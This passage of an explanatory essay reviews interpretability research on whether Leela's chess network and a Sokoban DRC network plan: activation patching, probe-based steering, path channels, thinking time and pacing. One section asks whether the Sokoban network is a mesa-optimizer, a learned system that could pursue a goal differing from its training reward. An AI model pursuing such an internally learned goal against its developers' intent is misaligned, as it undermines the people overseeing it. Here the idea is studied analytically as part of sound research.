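| 123 | Three different squares | Intermediate | None stands out |
| 122 | 1st on one square, next two on another | Smallest | None stands out |
| 111 | All on the same square | Inseparable from the 1st move's effect | L11H10 and L11H13 |

The chess result is therefore strongest for one type of tactic, in which the player gives up a piece and then attacks elsewhere. In set 122, the player captures the piece the opponent has just moved, and such a recapture may need little look-ahead.

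In longer lines, later moves show a similar ordering. Patching the 5th move's square has a strong effect in set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233, so the pattern of the last three moves seems to matter more than how far ahead they are. In 11223 and 11234, L12H12 also carries information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st's. Cruz infers that Leela applies similar mechanisms at different depths. Some sets, including 12334 and 12344, do not fit this hypothesis. It also comes from the same data that support it, so it needs to be tested on new puzzles.

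L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, plays a similar role in some five-move puzzles and matters more when there is no mate. Leela seems to have several specialised parts that each carry information about later moves, and an experimenter who tested only one type of position could easily miss most of them.

To test whether Leela represents more than one line of play, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a reply and a follow-up to which Leela gave at least 70%. One of the two lines had to be the principal variation, which could not end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 positions qualified. The altered boards had to make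 both first moves worse, so that they would not favour one line from the start.

Patching the target of the first move in one line (B) consistently raised the log-odds of the first move in the other line (A). This is expected, because the probabilities add up to one, so any probability that B's first move loses goes to other moves. More interestingly, patching the target of B's third move often raised the log-odds of A's first move too, and the same held with A and B swapped.

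Some of that second effect may also be arithmetic. Suppose Leela gives A's first move 50%, B's 45% and all others 5%. If a patch lowers the score of B's first move by 1 and leaves every other score alone, A's first move rises to 70%. This could happen even if the network never compared the two lines before the output. The experiment does show that the damage often stays within one line, with the follow-up in B supporting B's first move but not A's. General damage to the network would not be expected to help A. L12H12 likewise carries information from the third move to the first within each line, and hardly any between lines.

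The evidence is fairly thin. Cruz reports patching results for four groups of between 36 and 111 positions each, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Jenner described to Filan a related, unpublished test that his team tried on a few puzzles, in which two different first moves each started a similar mating sequence. Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team intervened on one move, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the sum of the separate effects, as it would if either mate alone were enough for the network to evaluate the position as won. This comes closer to a comparison of lines, because the estimate of winning chances is a separate output in which the two moves do not compete for probability.

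### Steering the Sokoban network

The chess interventions only remove information. Jenner told Filan that his team had not shown that adding a probe's vector could make Leela play a different move of their choosing. In Sokoban, researchers have done something similar by writing a new direction into the network's plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the weights of their own probes to do it. Let *p* be a probe's weights for one answer, such as "a box will leave this square upward", and let *h* be the activations at that square. The probe's score for "up" is the product *h*·*p*. The aim is to raise this score to a chosen level *α* while changing the activations as little as possible, and the solution is

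*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) / |*p*|².

The edit moves the activations along *p*, because any movement perpendicular to *p* would make the change larger without raising the score. In an example with two activations instead of the real 192, *p* = (3, 4), *h* = (3, −1) and *α* = 30. The score is 9 − 4 = 5, which is 25 below *α*. Since |*p*|² is also 25, the edit adds *p* once, producing *h*′ = (6, 3) and a score of 18 + 12 = 30. If the score had already been above 30, the edit would have done nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero, so that the old direction would not compete with the new one.

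They searched for the best value of *α*, because low values had no effect and high ones could make the agent act at random. They then applied the edits on hard levels and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

| What the edit changes | Average success | "Best case" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
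| Which box the agent will move next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Probes can decode all of these features to some degree, but the box directions clearly have a causal role, while the others have little. The next-box probe had a higher F1 score than the agent-direction probe, yet editing the next-box representation changed behaviour slightly less often than editing the agent's directions.

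The "best case" column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions for a box worked without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three because they noticed that edits to a box's direction tended to fail when the new push would leave the box stuck. If edits fail for that reason, the network is taking account of where an imposed move leads, which would be evidence of planning over outcomes. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would yield at least one success 87% of the time, and three attempts at 7.1% would do so 20% of the time. The reported 82.5% and 20.7% are close to these values, so they give little support to the idea that deadlocks explain the failures. Directly comparing edits that would trap a box with edits that would not could settle the question.

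Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that their intervention may have disrupted the network by making its activations contradictory. They edited only the square that the box or the agent currently occupied, so the activations for the other squares still contained the old plan.

The edits rarely had lasting effects. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. On the fifth step, with no further edits, the agent switched to a shorter path. The network evidently keeps working on its plan as the board changes, rather than just carrying out a stored list of moves.

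In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues report steering the agent with much higher success, using a simpler edit that adds the probe's weights to the activations. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated each design to make eight levels, for a total of 200 of each kind. Without the edit, the agent takes the shorter option. The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" at every step. It also wrote a direction onto the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had passed it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the entire level by the longer route.

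The interventions worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's path and 56% to 81% for the box's route, depending on the layer edited. Random vectors of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent and 4% to 32% for the box, and results varied greatly between random probes. Random vectors may work this often because most of the edit falls on the short route, where several kinds of disturbance could make the route look closed.

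The 7.1% and the 90% or more for the agent conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differed. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks, which closed off the short path, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so those marks had contributed much of the effect on the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tried to change the agent's direction at its current square, in difficult levels where its next steps depend on which box it has to push. In Bush and colleagues' hand-made levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so changing the path does not conflict with the box plan.

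A small experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues supports this reading. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent normally walked three steps to the right, turned back and went left. After a single edit to the network's representation of the agent's direction on the first step, the agent followed the chosen path to the end. They conclude that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. The two teams also used different networks, definitions of the agent's direction and criteria for success, so the size of the difference between their results means little. The probes partly read channels that only correlate with the plan, so the edits to individual channels in the later analysis of the weights are a cleaner test than either team's probe-based edits.

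### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

A sceptic could accept all the chess results and still deny that Leela looks ahead. Suppose it had learned in training to sacrifice a knight next to the king whenever a rook could then reach the opened file. Applying this pattern would require moving information about h4 to g6, so patching h4 or cutting the connection between the two squares would do damage. The interventions show that Leela *uses* information stored on the square of a later move, but not how it produced that information. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

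This objection is somewhat weaker given how general the pattern would have to be. It would have to cover thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares, represent the specific 3rd move in a form that a simple probe can read, and extend to the 5th move in some cases. A mechanism that did all this would use representations of later moves to choose the present one, which is what look-ahead means, whether or not it began as a pattern. The objection remains as strong against the claim that the network plans over outcomes. That would require the expected position to affect the choice, and the piece-movement heads are the only chess evidence that bears directly on this.

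Writing in a new future move would be a stronger test. If an experimenter replaced the represented mate on h4 with a mate on another square, and Leela then chose the move that prepares the new mate, the later layers would have to be using the represented move to choose one that prepares for it. The Sokoban edits also write in new moves, but most of them test a different link. Changing the direction stored at a box's current square shows that the plan controls the push from that square, whereas look-ahead requires a later move to influence an earlier one. The levels with two routes come closer to testing this, because Bush and colleagues marked squares that the agent or box had not yet reached, and its route changed before it got there. They also specified only the first square of the detour, so the network had to find the rest. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps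 follows the long route.

These results do not identify the algorithm Leela uses. Working back from an attractive mate and working forward from the available moves would both send information from h4 to g6, so cutting that connection would harm either procedure. On their conference poster, Jenner and colleagues claim without qualification that transformers can learn to implement look-ahead in a single pass. In the paper, they list as limitations that they have no precise description of how Leela does it and did not test whether it compares lines of play.

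Working backward from mate and working forward from the current position should give different results on boards where a rook on h4 would give mate but no available move prepares it. Leela would still represent the rook's move if it worked backward, but not if it worked forward, because no first move would lead there. The puzzles in these experiments cannot include such boards, because each has a winning first move that Leela finds. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis on puzzles that Leela fails, which at least separates representing a winning line from playing it.

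## The planning procedure in the Sokoban network's weights

Intervening on a network's activations shows what it depends on for the boards tested. The weights are the same for every board, so a procedure read from them should also hold on untested boards. The Sokoban network is small enough for researchers to try to read its procedure this way. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trace how the network builds a plan, starting from the individual channels that hold it, though they describe the result as partial.

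### Path channels

The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes that read the plan from a weighted mixture of channels. The later analysis found that single channels represent the plan. A path channel marks the squares from which a box or the agent will move in one direction. For example, if a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square once a box is there.

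In the team's list, 20 channels mark box movements, 18 mark agent movements and 29 combine several directions. Another eight respond mainly to targets, and 21 have no label. Assigning the labels took some care because many channels hold a map shifted a square or two from the real board, and some mark a future move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one.

To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activations from facts about the level. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations when they used both the present contents of the squares and the moves to come, and 21% when they used the present contents alone. For agent channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. Using the present contents alone is a weak control for the same reason as the raw-observation control for the earlier probes, and the edits described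 below test the labels better.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This split matters when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times. Suppose the first box will leave the square to the right and the second will later leave it downward. The long-term box-down channel is active there well in advance, while the short-term one becomes active only after the first box has gone. Without the long-term channel, the two plans would conflict at that square. Together the channels predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen square where the movement happens has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it doesn't.

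A ConvLSTM has two places to keep a plan, which its update rule shows:

*c* = *f* ⊙ *c*′ + *i* ⊙ *j*

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*)

Here *c*′ is the cell state from the previous round, *h* is the hidden state, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The layer computes *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* from the board and from earlier hidden states. When the team replaced *c* with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by only 21%, and doing the same to *f* lowered it by less than 3%. Replacing *h*, *i*, *j* or *o* left the network unable to solve a single level. The plan evidently passes from step to step mostly through *h*, even though *c* is an LSTM's usual long-term memory. The convolution kernels that read *h* and compute the next round from it are therefore the place to look for a planning procedure.

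### From path segments to a single route

The network starts a path from both the box and the target. Its encoder, which turns the image into activations, has no nonlinear operations, so the team could multiply its weights by those of the next kernels and see directly which pixels excite which path channel. A box excites the box-right channel on squares a little to its right, and a target excites the same channel on squares a little to its left, from which a push to the right would bring a box closer. The two segments are not yet connected at this stage.

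Other kernels then lengthen the segments. Write *P*(*d*, *x*) for the activation that marks a box leaving square *x* in direction *d*, and *x* + *d* for the next square in that direction. In simplified form, the kernels make these connections:

- *P*(*d*, *x*) raises *P*(*d*, *x* + *d*), which extends a straight path forward.
- *P*(*d*, *x*) raises *P*(*d*, *x* − *d*), which extends it backward.
- *P*(*d*, *x*) raises *P*(*e*, *x* + *d*) for a direction *e* at right angles to *d*, which adds a turn. The same connection in reverse adds a turn when the path grows backward.

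The weights for straight extension are larger than those for turns, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. These patterns are clearest in averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels that link one box-down channel to another show the ideal pattern, but most do not.

A single kernel can extend a path by only one square at a time, but several layers hold channels for the same direction, and each layer can add a square. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason the network has so many channels that seem to do the same job. On a 20 by 20 level, the paths grew 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps.

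On their own, these kernels would extend a path through walls and past the target. Negative contributions to the path channels prevent this. In one example, the straight-extension kernels pushed a box-right path onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled the excess by adding negative values there.

The negative values also help the network abandon a bad path. The extension kernels spread negative values from a blocked square just as they spread positive values from a promising one. The end of the path weakens first, then the part before it, until the path has shrunk back to a square from which another route is possible. On the 20 by 20 level, after a path ran into a wall, negative activation spread back along it. A route to the right then replaced it from an earlier point and met the path growing from the target.

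To test whether the wall's negative values caused the retreat, the researchers made them positive. The network then tried to join the two paths through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when a path's activation had fallen by more than half in one step, just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, including competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable.

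When several paths are still possible, the short-term channels for different directions at each square suppress each other, so a small advantage grows until one direction remains. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can keep a plan for the second box while it moves the first.

### Two equally short routes

A box at the top left of an open two-by-two block can reach a target at the bottom right by going down and then right, or right and then down, if there is enough free floor around the block for the agent to push from any side. At the box's starting square, the network must settle on one first push.

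As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the box-down channel starts at 0.52 on the box's square and the box-right channel at 0.48. In each round, the rest of a channel's route adds support equal to the channel's current activation, and the rival's activation is subtracted. Each new value is therefore twice the old value minus the rival's old value, limited to between 0 and 1.

| Round | Box-down | Box-right |
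|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between the two directions' values triples each round, from 0.04 to 0.12 to 0.36, and the next round eliminates the weaker direction. Without the subtraction, both values would double each round until they reached 1, and then stay there.

Now suppose a wall on the bottom-left square blocks the route that starts downward, and that square passes back −0.6 instead of support. Box-down becomes 0.52 − 0.6 − 0.48 = −0.56, which is raised to 0 because it is negative. Box-right becomes 0.48 + 0.48 − 0.52 = 0.44, then 0.88, then 1. The route that starts rightward ends up stronger, despite starting slightly weaker, because the downward route has lost its support.

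The team's own two-route level behaved much like the first case. Both routes began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, the winning route starts by going down. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so those kernels cause the competition in that level. My invented rule is much simpler than the network, which spreads the same process over several channels and layers.

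The network then converts the winning box path into an action. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies a box-down path into an agent-down channel one square higher. Agent channels then extend their own paths across the floor with the same kind of kernels. Four more channels, one for each direction, mark the agent's next few moves. Another four spread the chosen action over the whole board, where the final part of the network can easily read it.

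### Removing and editing the plan

The first test of the whole account removes stored information. At each step, the team replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network computes when it starts with an empty memory and receives only the previous board. The channels can still take part in short calculations, but they lose anything carried over from earlier in the episode.

On levels of medium difficulty, doing this to 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. If that is a relative fall from the original 76.6%, the network still solved about 32% of the levels. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the team also did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the long-lasting information, but the other channels carry some useful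 information too.

The count of 59 appears to leave out the eight channels that pass on the next action, since the box, agent and combined channels add up to 67. Those eight probably need little memory, because they can copy the current plan again at every step. Including them in the other 37 would make that group look less important for choosing actions than it is, but wouldn't affect the conclusion about where the plan is stored.

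The second test edits the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Over 10,000 steps of play, edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and edits to the agent channels in 53.2%. Editing both together succeeded in 88.1%. The paper attributes the low score for the agent channels to the fact that they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, while the test included steps where it was. Scoring only the steps without a push would show whether this explains the whole gap.

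An edit counts as a success in these figures if it produces any alternative action, so they are best compared with the "best case" scores of the 2024 probes, which were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Single channels do only slightly better than the probes for boxes, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, but far better for the agent. The agent result would be expected if the agent probe had put much of its weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

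Editing the channels that pass on the next action succeeded in about 99% of cases. This confirms the channels' labels but provides little evidence about planning, because they are so close to the output that editing them is nearly the same as changing the answer.

A third test changes the weights. The original network solves the level with the blocked path at 20 by 20 squares but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40, where activations fade as the path gets longer. If this fading causes the failures, stronger kernels should fix them. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve the 40 by 40 version. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on that level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

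A hypothetical example shows why the useful range might be narrow. If a path kept 85% of its strength from one square to the next, 9% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, so the path would hold its strength. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, so a path would grow stronger with each square, even if it led nowhere, and negative values might no longer be able to cancel it.

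The successful change scaled all the kernels that read the hidden state, including many that have nothing to do with extension. The team also tried scaling only the path-channel kernels, a more direct test of its account, and reports that this worked less well. The result fits the explanation that long paths fade, but other functions of the network may also have needed strengthening.

### Other training runs and unexplained channels

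To check whether the original network's solution was unusual, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. They automatically labelled a channel if its activations predicted a type of movement with an AUC above 95%. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, in similar numbers to the original. Each of the five networks had between 21 and 31 channels for boxes and between six and eight for the agent. All four also had kernels that extend paths forward and backward. Most showed the full pattern of competition, in which each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others.

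This replicates the description of the channels and kernels, but the reported ablations, edits and wall tests were done on the original network. The evidence that these parts cause its behaviour therefore still comes from one training run. All five networks also share the DRC architecture, and the authors acknowledge that a transformer might learn something different, even for the same game.

The team also looked at saved copies of the original network to find out when competition emerged. They used the measure

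(*s* − *r*) / (|*s*| + |*r*|),

where *s* is the average weight from a direction to itself and *r* the average weight from one direction to another. It rose from −1 to +1 by 19 million steps of play, less than 1% of the training. The authors describe this as a rapid transition, but the formula exaggerates it. Whenever *s* is positive and *r* negative, the result is exactly +1, even if both are tiny. The measure shows when the signs became right, while the weights themselves continued to grow for the rest of training.

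Much remains unexplained. The team lists the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but writes in the main text that some of them, which it calls heuristics, are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The known kernels also don't explain why paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading evenly. The agent sometimes saves steps by working on one box, switching to a second and returning to the first, but the team cannot say how the network determines when to switch. In other levels, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle alters the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

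### A transition model for one box at a time

A push to the right moves a box from *x* to the square on its right, and the extension kernels connect activations on exactly those two squares. The authors conclude that the kernels represent part of a transition model. The chess experiments could not establish this for the chess network.

The lines that the kernels draw from boxes and targets represent how a box will travel. Each point on a line gives a later position of the box and its next movement. It determines which way the agent will push a box that gets there, and changing the activation usually changes the push. A sceptic could describe the same weights as a drawing procedure, since a network could draw lines that avoid walls without representing anything about pushing. But the lines in this network determine the pushes, so they represent the box's path even if the procedure that produces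 them is called drawing.

The negative values at walls are further evidence of a transition model. They encode that some actions will not work, and reversing their sign made the network plan a route through a wall. The paper also cites mechanisms that update the plan after the agent has moved. I find these less convincing, because by then the network can see the new board and does not have to predict it.

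The paper describes the kernels as part of a transition model. They capture how one box moves when nothing else changes. A complete model for Sokoban would also represent that moving one box can open or close a route for another, and that the agent must be able to walk to the correct side of each box. The long-term channels and the agent's own paths deal with some of this. But these interactions depend on the order in which the agent moves the boxes, and the paper has no explanation yet for that order.

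Even so, this is the most direct evidence of planning over outcomes in either game. The network represents where a box will be after a series of pushes and uses this to choose the first push. The evidence is much stronger for the path of a box than for the state of the whole board.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal. Training is the first optimizer, since it adjusts the weights to increase reward. The trained network is a second optimizer if it searches internally for ways to reach a goal. Its goal may differ from the reward, and researchers worry that a capable system could pursue such a goal competently in situations where nobody wants it to.

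Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They use "agentic" to exclude an earlier proposed example, in which a transformer performs a form of linear regression while it processes its input. They argue that the network has the four components of a classical search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, heuristics that influence which paths to extend, and a value function that selects a plan. For the value function, they point to the activations of the path channels, which collect support along a path, lose it when the path is blocked, and determine which direction wins. In 2024, the same team had failed to find values attached to plans. They are more cautious in their conference slides than in the paper, claiming only "sort of a value function", although they still call the network a concrete example of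 a mesa-optimizer.

The best reason for doubt is the paper's own finding that path activations do not capture the length of a plan at all. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a good value function should prefer short plans. The network does produce a separate estimate of future reward that reflects length, probably by counting the active squares in the path channels, but it does not use that estimate to choose between paths.

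The network usually chooses shorter paths because they are complete sooner. The team showed this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each, and the network chose the longer one because its final stretch let the straight-extension kernels reach the target with a higher activation. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter route. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 even before discounting, so a system that compared the plans by expected reward would have chosen the shorter route both times.

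Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores all routes one step at a time and returns the first that reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes, because shorter ones finish first. The network's method is similar, except that it favors straight stretches and an experimenter can make it choose the wrong route by giving that route a head start. Breadth-first search counts as search even though it doesn't score each plan. But the way the network chooses between its two routes doesn't meet the team's stricter 2024 definition, under which search selects a plan by the value of its predicted outcome.

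It is also unclear whether the network represents a goal. A target starts a path and stops it from growing further, but a network could do both by treating targets as cues for drawing lines, without representing a solved level as something to bring about. Nothing in the known mechanism compares a predicted final board with a solved one. The cue does have the effect one would want from a goal, since the same kernels build a different route when the target is in a different place and try another when the first is blocked. But a thermostat also responds to its setting, so this kind of response may not be enough to make it useful to study the network's goals.

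The term "optimizer" can apply to a network that follows a simple procedure. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project from FAR AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban analysis, describes a network that solves mazes by marking dead ends until only the correct path remains. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because the method works for any two points in a maze, but says its range of possible goals is too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network does considerably more, because it must move several boxes with pushes it can't undo. However, its known goals are still all of one kind, connecting boxes to targets.

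Readers raised related doubts about the team's 2024 forum post *Pacing outside the box*, which preceded the analysis of the weights. One asked whether the network used extra computing time to search or only to extract more complex features from the current board, and noted that Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search internally through a space of possibilities. The later analysis largely answers this question by showing that the network extends alternative paths, abandons some and selects among others. Another reader doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, which consistently chooses whatever leads to the outcome it values most. The level with the planted routes supports that doubt.

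On the evidence so far, I would call the network a learned planner with a narrow, built-in goal. I would call it a "mesa-optimizer" only if that term also covers breadth-first search. Tests on levels where the first path to connect would block another box could support a stronger claim. A network that only connects boxes to targets should keep that path, while one that evaluates outcomes should switch to a slower path that leaves the level solvable.

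## Thinking time, larger levels and the question of search

The claim that the DRC plans came six years before the analysis of its weights, and at first it rested only on behaviour. Guez and colleagues reasoned that a planner works out an answer for the current position, so it should cope with new layouts and need fewer examples than a system that has to learn each response separately. They also expected a planner to play better with more time to compute.

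Guez and colleagues tested how well the agents handled new positions by running networks trained on four-box levels on levels with up to seven boxes. With seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3), by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer run once per step, and by 34% for an earlier agent with a built-in way of simulating future moves. They also trained both DRC networks on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was then 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, and DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower.

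These results are weaker evidence of planning than they look. When the same team trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves, the larger one again generalised better, as larger networks often do on tasks that involve no planning. A ResNet, a deep feedforward network with no memory, solved 96% of unseen ordinary levels after a billion steps of training, against 99% for DRC(3,3). Two designs that copy the structure of planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. We can therefore infer little from a high score about how a network reaches it. The DRC even outperforms MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches with a learned model of the game, but Bush and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

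Extra computing time is a better test, because a fixed response to a position should not improve when the network sees the same position again. Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium levels, the harder set, the DRC networks improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is not arranged as a grid, did not improve, so memory alone is not enough to produce the gain.

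### Thinking steps and pacing

In a thinking step, the network processes the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. For DRC(3,3), each step adds nine layers of computation and no new information. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that six thinking steps at the start raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to 81.3%, and that the gain shrank slightly as the number of steps increased to 16. Their 2025 paper gives ten steps for the same gain, but the earlier paper's breakdown of results supports six. The network solved 6.87% of the medium levels only with six thinking steps and 2.23% only without them.

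The 2.23% is odd for a planner, because a search program that keeps the best plan it has found does not lose that plan by running longer. The DRC has no obvious safeguard like this, and in training it would rarely have processed the same board many times in a row.

Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions and an early push that looks attractive. On levels that the network solves only with six thinking steps, it puts the first box on a target about four moves too early when it has no thinking steps. In one of these levels, the network without thinking steps pushes a box one square to the right, then blocks the way for a third box while trying to bring a second to its target. After six thinking steps, it deals with the second box first, which leaves room for the others.

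Part of the benefit comes from stopping the agent from moving before its plan is ready. But even without thinking steps, the first box reaches its target after step six on average, so in many levels the network had already had that much time to compute and still made the hasty push. During the thinking steps, the chains of box directions decoded by the probes also grow longer and their F1 score rises, even across the three repeats within a single step. The higher solve rate is the evidence that the plans improve, because a bad plan that had settled would also have a high F1 score.

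Most of the gain from thinking time appears within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. After that, the gain keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the network learns better rules of thumb for them.

The agent gets no thinking steps in ordinary play, but it sometimes gains time by pacing, or walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty and delays every later reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. They also replaced cycles of *N* steps with *N* thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same course for at least 30 steps as it had after the cycle,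 so in those levels it apparently needed the extra time rather than the movement.

If the agent paces because its plan is unfinished, the plan should be poor when a cycle starts and improve during the cycle. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box directions was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same point in other episodes. The score rose 60% faster during cycles than elsewhere (0.96 versus 0.60 points per step).

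The faster rise does not show that the network computes differently while it paces. A plan that starts at 51.1% has 48.9 points left to gain, and one that starts at 68.1% has 31.9. Relative to that remaining distance, both improve by about 2% per step:

0.96 / 48.9 ≈ 0.020 and 0.60 / 31.9 ≈ 0.019.

The researchers matched the two groups by time step but not by plan quality, so the difference in speed could reflect how much of the plan was left to fix. The low score at the start of the cycles is more informative because it shows that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor.

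The original agent had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could wait at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for a move remained 0.1. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more of their cycling steps the agents replaced with waiting, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. An agent that walked in circles by mistake would have had no reason to make this exchange. If the agents weighed the benefit of more computation against the penalty, one might expect this total to rise when the penalty for waiting was halved. It didn't, possibly because further steps would have brought too little benefit even at the lower penalty.

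The network may also pace without representing a decision to do so. The probe for pacing largely failed, and the agent may wander until one of its box paths is strong enough to determine a push. Training would preserve this habit if the extra time raised the reward by more than the penalties lowered it.

### Larger levels and a network without memory

The convolutional layers of the DRC work on a board of any size, but the block that turns their output into an action accepts only 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this block with small probes that read the next action at every square, and a formula that combines the readings over the board. They fitted the formula on 3,000 ordinary-sized levels and left the convolutional layers unchanged.

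They then tested the modified network on a public collection of levels, many of them larger than any in its training.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Much of the difficulty comes from the levels' design, since the score was low even on levels of the original size. Some failures may also come from the replacement block, which matched the original block's action only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. The largest levels solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The network is very unlikely to have solved them by memorising arrangements of an 8 by 8 playing area, but it could have used rules that apply equally well anywhere on a board, whether or not those rules amount to planning.

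For most levels in the collection, two to four thinking steps helped, but adding more did not help further. One level needed 128 steps, while the network could solve another with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more.

A reader of *Pacing outside the box* asked what would happen if someone lengthened a corridor, which adds steps to a solution without adding choices. A planner that treated the corridor as one long move would be unaffected. The 2024 paper includes a similar test, in which the agent must push boxes along a winding route to the far side of the board. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. The later analysis of the weights found that the activations that mark a path fade with distance, and extra thinking time may not restore them, which could explain the failure. The network seems to plan square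 by square, with no shorter way to represent a stretch without choices.

The same team's ResNet helps to distinguish having a plan from improving it over an episode. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC, but solves only 59.4% of medium levels. The earlier probes decoded its future box moves about as easily as the DRC's. Its plan improves mostly in the early and middle layers, but the network computes the plan afresh at every step, so it does not get better as an episode goes on. Thinking steps cannot help, because the same board always produces the same activations. The ResNet almost never paces, since returning to an earlier position would usually lead it to make the same moves again.

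A network can therefore contain a readable plan and still completely fail the extra-time test. Leela's policy network is also feedforward, so we can't use that test to determine whether it plans.

### Does the Sokoban network search?

In one version of their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call the behavioural evidence highly suggestive of a search algorithm, though it does not exclude heuristics that take several steps. In the current version, they conclude with low confidence that the network performs no explicit search. They had found no two plans represented at the same time and no values that might decide between plans. They had also found no correlation between the number of thinking steps a level needs and the work it requires from A\*, a standard search algorithm.

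A\* always continues from the position with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps taken so far and *h* estimates the number still needed. In this comparison, *h* was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Levels where a box is close to a target but has to go a long way round are therefore expensive for A\*. A different search procedure would find different levels difficult, so the missing correlation is evidence only against something that resembles A\* with this particular estimate.

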